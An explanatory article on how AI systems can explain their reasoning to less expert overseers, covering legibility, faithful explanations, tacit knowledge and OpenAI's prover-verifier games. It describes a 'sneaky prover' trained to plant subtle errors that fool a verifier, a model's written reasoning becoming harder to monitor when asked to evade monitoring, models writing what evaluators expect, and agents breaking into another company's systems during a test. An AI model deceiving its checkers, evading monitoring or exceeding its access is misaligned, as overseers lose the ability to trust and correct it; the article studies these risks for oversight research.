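# Explaining AI Reasoning to Less Expert Human Overseers

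## What it means to oversee a system that knows more than you do

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means judging, approving or correcting what an AI system produces or does. This has become harder because large language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer questions in mathematics and science that the people responsible for the answers could not answer themselves. One remedy is to ask the system to explain its reasoning, but how well this works depends a good deal on who reads the explanation and what else that person can check.

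### A screening test and a signature

Suppose a hospital administrator, a lawyer by training who knows no statistics, must decide whether to approve a letter telling patients what a positive screening result means. About 1 in 1,000 people who come for routine screening have the disease. The test catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. An AI system drafted the letter, which puts the chance that someone with a positive result is ill at about 2%. That figure looks absurdly low to her for a test that catches 99% of cases.

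She is the *overseer* here, the person responsible for judging, approving or correcting what the system produces. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out AI research, defines *oversight* of a process as understanding it and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing outputs for errors. If she signs because the draft looks professional, she does neither, so she is not overseeing the system in this sense. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it, similarly requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Someone who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one can still stop the system, but has no basis for deciding when to do so.

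Her obstacle is the *expertise gap*, the difference between what the system can do in a field and what its overseer can do or follow there. If the hospital's statistician took her place, the gap would nearly close, although the system would be the same. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* uses a related term, the oversight gap, for the shortfall between the oversight a process needs and the oversight people achieve. Missing expertise is one cause of that shortfall, but too few staff or monitoring tools can also cause it.

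The 2% is *correct*, which means only that it is the right answer, whether or not anyone can see why. Suppose the system supports it with a single line: prior log-odds −6.91, likelihood ratio 19.8, posterior log-odds −3.92, probability 0.019. Every number is accurate, and a statistician could confirm the line in a minute, but the administrator can do nothing with it. *Legibility* is how easily a given reader can follow an output well enough to spot its errors, so this line is legible to the statistician but not to the administrator. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a psychological study of when people rely on AI, includes a similar hypothesis in its model, that explanations bring more understanding to users who already know more about AI.

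Specialists can be in her position too. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts, most of their content produced by a model it had not yet made public. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of the colleague's favourite problems. That month Dongryul Kim, a postdoctoral number theorist in London, found that an OpenAI proof bore directly on his research and simplified it. According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), he told the Financial Times that he did not know whether anyone yet understood the proof.

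Suppose the system instead explains the 2% by counting people. Of 100,000 people screened, 100 have the disease, and the test catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 are healthy, and the test wrongly flags 5% of them, which is 4,995 people. So 5,094 people get a positive result and 99 of those are ill, a little under 2%. The administrator can follow this with a calculator, and she could also catch a mistake in it. If the system had written 499 instead of 4,995, the final figure would have been about 17%, and she would have found the error when she multiplied 99,900 by 5%. An error like this is fairly easy to live with because she can find it herself. Mathematicians reading the OpenAI release caught some errors in much the same way. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication, because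 a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected two related ones, and that it revised 14 others.

An answer can also be easy to read without being legible in this sense. "The test wrongly flags only 5% of healthy people, so a positive result is 95% likely to be right" is badly wrong because it ignores how few people have the disease. But it is shorter than the tally and sounds like common sense, and the administrator would see nothing on the page that reveals the error. If she signs that letter, she makes the mistake researchers call *over-reliance*, which is accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong.

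A *faithful explanation* reports the reasoning that actually produced the answer. The system may have arrived at 2% through the tally of 100,000 people, or it may equally have copied the figure from a leaflet about a similar test and composed the tally afterwards to fit. The administrator would read the same words either way. The difference matters to her because, if the 2% came from a leaflet, next month's letter about a different test may also carry a leaflet's figure, with an equally tidy tally. Researchers who study the inner workings of models look for this sort of mismatch. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes tools from Google DeepMind that compare the reasoning a model communicates with its internal state to find discrepancies.

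### What training rewards

Some of these differences come from how developers train the systems. They first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes many responses to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make responses with above-average rewards more likely. The result therefore depends heavily on the scoring rule. One option is to score correctness, with a reward of 1 if the final answer matches an answer key, the program passes its tests or a proof checker accepts the proof, and 0 otherwise. The *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes while working on a problem, is often not scored separately. On the administrator's question, the line of log-odds and the tally both end at 1.9%, so both receive a reward of 1, and the reward doesn't favour the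 version she can read. In 2024, OpenAI researchers measured a loss of legibility under this kind of training.

The other common choice is human approval. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to thousands of these choices, commonly so that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Under that formula, a response that scores one point higher than the other should win about 73% of comparisons. Developers train the main model to raise its reward model scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This method can reward qualities that no answer key covers, such as whether the letter would frighten a patient needlessly. But if the raters know as little statistics as the administrator does, many of them will prefer the 95%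 answer to the 2% one, and training will then make the 95% answer more likely. Developers also combine the two rewards, so a finished model may show the effects of both.

### Understanding the reasoning or verifying the outcome

The administrator has two ways to become confident in the 2%. She can understand the reasoning by following the tally, or she can verify the outcome from the hospital's records. The hospital had 510 positive results last year, and follow-up examinations confirmed the disease in 10 of those patients, which is about 2%. A *verified outcome* is a result confirmed by a test, experiment or machine check that does not depend on understanding how anyone reached it. The records can support a figure even if she could never follow its derivation. For a new test the hospital has not used yet, there are no records to check, but she can redo the tally with the new numbers.

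According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, convincing other people that a mathematical result is true was until recently the same act as explaining why it is true, since only someone who followed a proof could check it. *Proof assistants*, programs such as Lean that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, have separated the two. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used Lean to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he said he did not yet fully understand.

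How far an overseer can rely on outcomes depends on whether there is an easy way to check them. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics teaching, distinguishes bounded checks, where verifying an answer takes much less effort than producing it, from unbounded ones. Unbounded checks include deciding whether a growth process calls for an exponential or a logistic model, or whether a step in a proof is valid rather than merely plausible. The paper claims that these require essentially the competence needed to do the work, and often more. It adds that the tasks for which AI is most tempting tend to have no bounded check. The paper argues from examples rather than an experiment, but the OpenAI release fits its argument reasonably well. According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. For the rest, somebody has to read the manuscript. Andrew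 Sutherland of MIT worries about that part, though he expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable.

The outcome route can provide meaningful oversight, as it does for the administrator who is evaluating the 2% with 510 records in front of her. Some writers would disagree, including *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, which holds that human oversight becomes superficial without explainability because people cannot meaningfully evaluate outputs they do not understand. That is too strong if taken literally, but it is more persuasive for decisions where the outcome arrives too late to help or where nobody keeps the records.

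### Who chooses what the overseer sees

Tailoring an explanation to an overseer determines what evidence she has. Suppose the system shortens the tally because she is a lawyer, and tells her, "Because the disease is rare, most positive results are false alarms, and only about 2 in 100 people with a positive result are ill." This is true for routine screening. But the hospital sends the same letter to patients whose doctors referred them because of symptoms, and perhaps 1 in 10 of those patients has the disease. With that number, the tally gives 9,900 true positives and 4,500 false ones, so a patient with a positive result has about a 69% chance of being ill. The shortened version leaves out the one number the lawyer was in a position to question, the starting figure of 100 ill people in 100,000. If she had seen it, she might have asked whether it held for everyone on the mailing list.

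An AI system can leave an assumption out of a summary without intending to mislead anyone. Every summary omits something, and when the system writes the summary, its output determines which of its assumptions reach the person who is supposed to judge them. A human adviser has the same power over a manager, but AI systems can involve so much material that even expert overseers have little alternative to relying on such summaries. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. The outside investigators knew the field well, but they had so much evidence to go through that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents", in a passage that VandeHei and Allen quote. Other AI systems therefore selected much of what the investigators saw of the incident.

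### How the gap is widening

The expertise gap has grown very fast as AI systems have improved. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, and each can take an expert weeks to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 OpenAI model. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for the company's new flagship model of that name.

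The last figure comes from OpenAI's own table and covers a slightly different set of problems, because Epoch AI issued a corrected version in June 2026 with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. According to systems-analysis.ru, two of the 43 are public and the main scores use only the private ones, so 97.6% would be 40 problems out of 41. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set, with their solutions. That access does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had seen and 55% of those it had not, though this is not direct evidence about the newer model. Together, these caveats can't easily account for a rise from 13% to nearly 100%.

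AI systems can saturate a benchmark and still be some way from mastering mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested five AI systems on 68 problems that were open as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem, and required a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. This result is less reassuring for oversight than it looks, because no person had solved these problems either. An expertise gap exists whenever a system knows more than its particular overseer, and very few overseers could solve problems that take specialists weeks.

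Overseers may also be losing expertise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, describes a dilemma in which relying on AI systems erodes the expertise people need to oversee them, because they get less practice. The paper traces this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on automation. *Ascertaining Learning* makes a similar argument about students, saying that AI-assisted study is least likely to build the competence that overseeing AI requires. Neither claim is supported by a measurement as clear as a benchmark score.

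Some evidence also suggests that more capable models can leave less for an overseer to read. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. The company attributes this to the model's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. It says the model still appears to struggle to conceal its reasoning on complex tasks.

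Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL raised these concerns in a general warning in the journal *Science* in June 2026. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they argue that AI systems now help to design and refine other AI systems in cycles that can outpace human understanding, so that performance improves while the mechanisms behind it become harder to explain. They also expect that AI agents communicating with one another may drift away from language people can follow, and that people may gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding the systems. Their warning is a forecast and an argument. They do not ask anyone to understand every parameter, and they think partial insight is worthwhile if it catches a risk early. They recommend that systems contributing to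 their own development also generate explanations that people can examine, but they warn that a model able to recognise an evaluation could produce what its evaluators expect to read instead of its underlying reasoning.

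## Why an honest explanation can fail to reach a less expert reader

An overseer may be unable to follow an AI system's explanation even when the system is right and reports its reasoning truthfully. She may lack concepts that the reasoning uses, or the time to learn them. The system may also have knowledge it cannot put into words, or concepts for which she has no equivalent. Extra time helps her learn a missing concept, but it does little when nobody can state the knowledge.

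### Missing prerequisites

Suppose the hospital administrator now has to approve a change in how intensive-care patients receive piperacillin, a type of penicillin. The system correctly recommends a steady drip instead of separate doses through the day. To use invented numbers, say the recommendation depends on 12 concepts, and she knows 4 of them: dose, concentration, infection and kidney function. The other 8 include half-life, protein binding and the lowest concentration that stops a given bacterium from growing. At 20 minutes each, she would need 160 minutes to learn them. She has 15 minutes, which is too little to learn even one.

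A different route to the same conclusion may need fewer than 12 concepts. The tally of 100,000 people used only multiplication and reached the same 2% as the line of log-odds. Some conclusions may have no route that short, in which case the system can offer an analogy. It might compare the patient's body to a bath with the drain open. Pouring in a bucket every few hours makes the water level rise and fall, while a tap left running at the right rate keeps it above a line on the side. The analogy takes about two minutes instead of 160, and it correctly conveys why a steady drip keeps the drug's concentration above a threshold.

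The bath analogy also assumes that staying above the line is what matters. That is true of piperacillin, but for gentamicin, another antibiotic, the height of the peak matters more, so doctors often give it as one large daily dose. If the system had wrongly recommended a steady drip of gentamicin, the bath analogy would have sounded just as convincing. To catch that error, the administrator would have to learn about the threshold and the difference between drugs that depend on time above it and drugs that depend on peak level, which takes 40 minutes in the invented numbers.

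Readers often don't notice what an explanation leaves out. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations that lacked information they needed, and found that participants often made up the missing part without realising it. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the administrator could easily do the same and assume that the bath covers all antibiotics.

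### Searching for shared ground

In the antibiotic example the system has an obvious place to start, because the administrator knows what a dose is. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model a case where the hard part is finding a starting point. They represent the explainer's knowledge as a network of N_R concepts, with links between concepts that fit together. The reader has her own network, and the two networks share N_K concepts. To explain a target concept that the reader lacks, the explainer must find a shared concept and a path of links from there to the target. Neither side can see the other's network, so the explainer tries one concept after another until it finds a shared one.

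The other assumptions make explanation as easy as possible. Both sides are honest, gain the same benefit B if the explanation succeeds, and incur a penalty for every attempt. The explainer can put everything it knows into words, and the reader receives every message perfectly. Every concept in the explainer's network links directly to every other, so any shared concept can serve as a bridge. The reader also accepts a path of any length, so the eight lessons that used up the administrator's time would not be a problem here.

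Under these assumptions, an explainer with N_R concepts, N_K of which the reader shares, needs N_R/(N_K + 1) attempts on average. An explainer with 300 concepts needs 150 attempts if the reader shares one of them, about 27 if the reader shares 10, and 10 if the reader shares 29. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the first few shared concepts.

The reader doesn't know how much she and the explainer share, and each failed attempt gives her a reason to lower her estimate. If she begins by treating every amount of overlap as equally likely, the chance of success is 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 on the second and 1/11 on the tenth. Another attempt is worthwhile only while that chance, multiplied by B, exceeds the effort it takes. If each attempt takes effort equivalent to a tenth of B, she should have given up by the tenth. But an explanation that would work may well exist, because with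 300 concepts and 10 shared, the first ten attempts all miss about 71% of the time. A reader who starts out confident that they share a lot will rationally keep going for longer.

Truong and colleagues say that a reader who runs out of time can either reject the answer or accept it on trust. They consider trust inferior to understanding, because someone who accepts a result without connecting it to what she knows cannot adapt it or pass it on. They therefore recommend that AI systems build up verifiable track records in particular fields, as calculators have. Their model has only two parties, so it leaves out the possibility of giving the decision to a pharmacist who shares more concepts with the system, as a hospital probably would.

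The paper is less convincing when it concludes that more knowledgeable explainers have a harder time and that trust may be permanently necessary. If the explainer's network grows from 300 concepts to 3,000, the expected search grows from 27 attempts to 273 if the overlap with the reader stays at 10, but only to about 30 if the overlap grows to 100. A language model trained on a large share of public writing has probably picked up much of what lawyers know along with the pharmacology. The paper's model also treats the concepts as unrelated draws, whereas one question about the reader's profession would settle dozens of them at once. So it shows that explanation can fail under good conditions, but not that it usually will.

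A real system can skip more of the search if it guesses more accurately what the reader knows. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) describes a robot whose decision surprises a person. The robot has to guess whether the person is missing a rule, such as that items of a certain size do not fit in the fridge, or a fact, such as the temperature on the patio.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a related skill, estimating how hard exam questions are for students. They gave 21 language models more than 4,000 questions with the correct answers. The average rank correlation between the models' estimates and real test-takers' results was 0.28, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated, though some small, old models pulled the average down. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 scored 0.34. The stronger models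 tended to underestimate how much students would struggle. On the medical licensing questions, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the items that students found hardest. Telling a model to answer like a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Averaging GPT-5's estimates over several imagined levels of student raised its score to 0.47, so noise is part of the problem. The researchers did not show the models examples of real student mistakes, which might have helped, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Exam difficulty is only a rough proxy for which concepts a particular overseer lacks. Still, the results are some evidence that a system can know a subject very well and be a mediocre judge of which parts need explaining.

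### Knowledge that does not go into words

Truong and colleagues assume that machines can articulate *tacit knowledge*, which is knowledge that people use but cannot state, such as how they recognise a face. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Research on Claude suggests that something similar may apply to AI systems. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a set of internal representations that the model can put into words. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call this set a "reportable subframe" within a band of the model's intermediate layers. If only part of the processing is reportable, an honest model may be unable to explain the rest.

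Writers disagree about why tacit knowledge is hard to put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins holds that the physics of riding a bicycle can be fully explained in principle, but that people cannot compute fast enough to use the rules while riding. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) disagrees, arguing that if-then rules cannot capture variables that continuously affect one another, however many rules someone writes. That is a good argument against if-then rules, but it does not show that no explicit account is possible, because equations often describe such variables.

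The evidence on whether language models can put knowledge into words is mixed. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) examined how well models can pass concepts to other models in words. For 65 of the concepts, larger models, better messages and richer inputs brought no improvement. The paper's examples of such concepts include a community's in-jokes and a persona held across a body of work. Further tests suggested that the models may never have had the knowledge, in which case there was nothing to articulate. However, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can infer unspoken knowledge from experts' decisions and describe it to novices. An observer might describe an AI system's knowledge in the same way, although the description could fit the system's behaviour without being faithful to how it works.

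An overseer who insists on reasons may reject sound judgements that rest on tacit knowledge. Suppose a system trained on several hundred thousand chest scans recommends repeating one patient's scan. The recommendation comes mostly from a faint overall pattern that the system cannot break down, but when the doctor asks why, it mentions the one thing it can describe, a small shadow. She recognises the shadow as a blur caused by the patient's breathing and cancels the repeat. She is right about the shadow, but the recommendation was sound and barely depended on it. If she accepted only recommendations whose reasons survived her scrutiny, she would lose much of what makes the system useful.

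A better explanation would state how much the shadow contributed to the rating and how the system has done on similar cases. Suppose it flagged 400 scans this way last year and 120 of them led to a finding that needed treatment (again, invented numbers). The doctor can then dismiss the shadow and still see that the remaining risk is not far below 30%. This works only if someone has kept the record and the patient resembles the earlier ones, and it doesn't help her spot an error in this scan. She needs to know how much weight each stated reason carries, because cancelling the repeat would have been reasonable if the shadow had accounted for most of the rating.

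### Concepts with no counterpart

Some explanations may fail because people have no word or concept for what the system has noticed. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and AlphaGo won the game. The paper suggests that the move came from a general pattern that people had not thought of and still do not understand. It recommends inventing new words for such concepts, so that people can refer to them, ask about them and combine them with words they already know.

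A new word doesn't teach anyone what it means. The paper adds that a concept has to be within the learner's reach with some help, which is why an experiment on teaching new chess concepts used grandmasters. It also says that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description would be long and cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" could still describe a house each time they needed to mention one. So a reader who has no counterpart for a concept may often be missing a prerequisite that takes much longer than 20 minutes to learn.

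In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove when one agent's concept must be translatable into another's. Their agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may use different internal concepts to do so. Each concept must account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so that once you know the concept, neither observation tells you anything more about the other. Alice can be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, exactly when someone could also work hers out from either observation alone. In that case, her concept is part of what the two observations share, and Bob's concept must capture everything they share.

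The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets the condition, because it can be estimated from any sizeable portion of the gas. The theorem gives no guarantee for a pattern that appears only in the whole picture. It also assumes that Alice and Bob already agree in their predictions about X₁ and X₂, and they often won't when there is an expertise gap. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that Bob's concept contains the information, and he may not be able to find it in 15 minutes.

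### Unexplainable and incomprehensible

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some failures of this kind are unavoidable for very advanced AI. He calls a decision *unexplainable* if no explanation of it is both 100% accurate and comprehensible, and *incomprehensible* if no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of it. If "comprehensible" means comprehensible to people, the two definitions cover exactly the same decisions. However, he uses the first term for cases where the system simplifies its explanation and loses accuracy, and the second for cases where it gives a full account that nobody can follow.

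In his main example of unexplainability, a neural network decides on mortgages using 100 facts about the applicant. Listing every fact and weight would be useless to the applicant, and naming only the top two would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed. But a short explanation can sometimes be exact. Suppose approval needs a score of 600, the applicant's income and debts have brought the score down to 400, and the other 98 facts could add at most 150. Then income and debts fully account for the refusal. If the other facts could add 250, the explanation would have to mention them. How often this happens depends on the network.

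He also compares explaining to lossless file compression. There are 2^N strings of N bits and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no lossless method can shorten them all. But a trained network's decision is not a random string, and the argument doesn't show that any particular decision is incompressible. His appeal to Gödel's theorem, that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system, has the same weakness.

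Yampolskiy predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above about 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against one another and do not measure how complicated an idea someone can eventually follow. He also concedes that people and superintelligent machines might be in the same class in theory, "given infinite time". That makes the barrier a practical limit of time and memory, both of which people already extend with paper, software and colleagues. It could still be impossible to overcome in some cases, and some computer proofs are already too long for anyone to read.

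Later work has made the argument about accuracy more rigorous. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model it explains must contain some error, though it may be tiny. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider explanations that reproduce a system's entire behaviour. They measure the complexity of the system's environment by the length of the shortest program that would produce the right outputs from the inputs. They prove that the length of such an explanation, plus a penalty for poor performance, cannot be much smaller than this complexity. So if the environment is complex and the system performs well, the explanation has to be long. They conclude that people should explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application. An overseer's question is usually narrower still. The administrator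 has to approve one recommendation about one drug, and neither theorem rules out a short, accurate explanation of that.

### Understanding in degrees

The best reply to these arguments is that understanding is rarely all or nothing and can build up over many conversations. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should keep track of what a user knows and where she is confused, and use this to choose what to explain next. This would also ease the guessing problem that Li and colleagues measured, since the reader can correct the model's picture of her as they go. If the administrator spent 15 minutes a week on the eight missing concepts, she would know them in 11 weeks and could use them on every later recommendation about antibiotics. The 160 minutes this takes is a lot to spend on one decision, but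 over a hundred decisions it is less than two minutes each.

She would also benefit long before the eleventh week. She could catch the gentamicin error after 40 minutes on the right two concepts, but would be no better able to catch it after the same time on protein binding and half-life. Yampolskiy objects that almost understanding something is very different from understanding it. He is right when the missing part would reverse the decision, and that is a reason to teach that part first.

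No experiment yet supports the proposal, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to evaluate because the reader's replies shape the explanation. They also say that it depends on a cooperative model and may sacrifice completeness, so it is less suitable for high-stakes work with potentially deceptive systems. Even with an honest system, it works best for overseers who face the same kind of decision repeatedly. If the administrator has to decide about the drip this afternoon, she could use a few of her 15 minutes to ask a pharmacist whether a steady level of this drug matters more than a high peak. She would know to ask only if the system had told her that the bath analogy depends on the answer.

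## How training for correct answers makes solutions harder to check

The administrator could not check the antibiotic recommendation because she lacked some pharmacology. Training can also make a solution hard to check for readers who already know every concept it uses. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first measured this trade-off between correctness and ease of checking in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (July 2024). They used grade-school word problems, such as how much two flatmates should each pay for paint, so their human judges knew all the mathematics. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, people checked its solutions less accurately and more slowly. A different kind of training restored the judges' accuracy, but the model kept only part of its gain in correctness.

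### Rewarding only the final answer

Kirchner and colleagues started with a large model from the GPT-4 family that they had lightly trained on mathematical text, including proofs and derivations written by people. Its solutions were easy to follow but often wrong. The researchers then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The only other training signal was a small penalty for diverging from the starting model.

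Accuracy rose steeply, but the solutions grew longer because the model began to solve each question in several ways. Late in training they became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. Solving a problem several times probably helps a model reach the right answer, and the reward did not penalize the clutter. Eventually the solutions hit the length limit and accuracy dropped sharply.

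The researchers then gave solutions from different stages of training to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was valid. The contractors had to judge the whole solution without a calculator or scratch paper, and guess if time ran out. They got no feedback on their judgements. Each saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements.

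The contractors could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when the starting model had written them. They took longer to label solutions from the model trained for correctness and made nearly twice as many errors on them, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on questions that the model could not reliably solve, where an overseer most needs to notice a mistake.

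### Completeness and soundness

To train a model to be legible, the researchers needed a definition that a computer could score. They call their version *checkability*. It involves a *prover*, the model that writes a solution, and a *verifier*, the person or model that judges it. In symbols, let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z gives the right answer to problem x and 0 if it doesn't, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score from 0 to 1. A prover π from a family of models H is checkable if two conditions hold:

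- *Completeness*: for every problem x, c(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1. The prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solution.
- *Soundness*: for every prover π′ in H and every problem x, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0 then v(x, π′(x)) = 0. The verifier rejects every wrong solution that any model of the same family could write.

A verifier needs to meet both conditions. It could avoid rejecting right solutions by accepting everything, or avoid being fooled by rejecting everything, but it would be useless either way. The hospital administrator could catch a slip in the tally, but her checking was not sound, because she could not see the error in the 95% letter. No person or neural network meets both conditions perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues measured how often the verifier accepted right solutions and how well it withstood a limited set of attempts to fool it.

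The game they used to train for checkability comes from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which adapted it from the theory of interactive proofs. In that theory, a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a trustworthy verifier that has limited computing power. Anil and colleagues rewarded the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover whenever the verifier answered yes, even if the correct answer was no. One question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign, and the verifier learned to look there. If the image had no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier looked at it and answered no.

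Whether the game produces honest checking depends on who commits to a strategy first and when the verifier sees the problem. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information about the answer. If the verifier already knows the problem when it chooses its strategy, it can simply pick the right answer without learning to check anything. The game works best when the verifier commits to a way of checking before it sees the problem, and the prover then looks for the best response. The verifier must then choose a method without loopholes, like an examiner who has to publish the marking scheme in advance. Anil and colleagues prove that, in this version, the two sides reach a stable outcome exactly when the checking is complete and sound. Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar result for mathematical solutions, but their proof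 assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which is not true of a language model.

### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used one large model as two provers by giving it different instructions. The *helpful prover* had to explain a correct solution in detail. The *sneaky prover* had to add a subtle flaw that changed the answer, without pointing it out. The verifier was a smaller model whose initial training, in the main experiment, used about a thousandth as much computing power. The researchers used half of their problems, all with known answers, to train the verifier and the other half to train the provers.

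The researchers began each round by training the verifier to score a right solution higher than a wrong solution to the same problem. The solutions came from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, and half were right. The researchers used the formula developers use to fit a reward model to human preferences, except that they used an answer key to determine which solution was better.

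They then held the verifier fixed and trained the prover. For each problem, they randomly assigned the model the helpful or the sneaky role, had it write a batch of solutions, and subtracted the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. A solution that scored above average received this difference as its reward if it suited the role, meaning it was right for the helpful prover or wrong for the sneaky one. If it did not suit the role, it received the negative of the difference. All other solutions received −1.

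In an invented example, the helpful prover writes four solutions, which the verifier scores 3, 1, 0 and −2. Only the first is wrong. The average score is 0.5, so the adjusted scores are 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5, and the rewards are −2.5, 0.5, −1 and −1. The last two solutions are correct, but the prover is penalised for both because the verifier scored them below average. Training therefore favours correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, which may be part of why it reaches lower accuracy than rewarding correctness alone. For the same four solutions, the sneaky prover's rewards would have been 2.5, −0.5, −1 and −1.

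The round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's right ones. The researchers then added solutions from that round to the verifier's training data, with the wrong ones marked as wrong, so that the verifier could learn from the tricks that had fooled it. They started the next round from fresh copies of the original models. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

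The researchers also tried a simpler reward, which gave a solution its verifier score if it suited the prover's role and −2 if it did not. This worked less well because the two provers soon wrote in different styles, which can let a verifier separate right solutions from wrong ones without checking any mathematics. Under the main reward, a very small model could tell the provers apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but no better than chance in the last one. Under the simpler reward, the provers remained easy to tell apart throughout. The administrator runs a similar risk if most of the right letters she sees are neatly laid out and most of the wrong ones are not. She might seem good at checking until she meets a neat letter with a mistake in it.

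### How capable the verifier has to be

The training worked similarly with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but it broke down with one that had used a ten-thousandth. One question in that run asked for the age of a man who is five times as old as his daughter, who is three times as old as a three-year-old. The correct answer is 45. The model wrote a string of sentences about defining useful concepts and then answered 385 dollars.

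Training also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to follow and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the work, while a verifier very similar to the prover makes mistakes the sneaky prover can easily predict. They also say they may have chosen poor settings for these sizes.

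Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers tested this by separately training new sneaky provers, each for up to 8,000 steps. From the second round on, none of them could fool verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, but some could still fool verifiers with a thousandth until the fifth round. If something similar holds for people, an overseer needs some minimum of competence before solutions written for a checker help her much. But nobody knows how a ratio of computing power translates into the gap between a lawyer and a pharmacology model, so the experiment does not show where that minimum lies.

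### How the sneaky prover's flaws changed

The sneaky prover's early mistakes were easy to see. One solution from the first rounds, to a problem about how many glasses of lemonade a seller had left, included speculation that his relatives had pressured him into selling it. Later solutions were mostly sound, with a single error. In one, Tom and Jerry split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet. The solution explains each step clearly, but it gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then correctly rounds 3.25 up, which gives 4 gallons instead of 3, and concludes that each of them pays $100 instead of $75. A reader with 45 seconds and no calculator could easily miss the division error.

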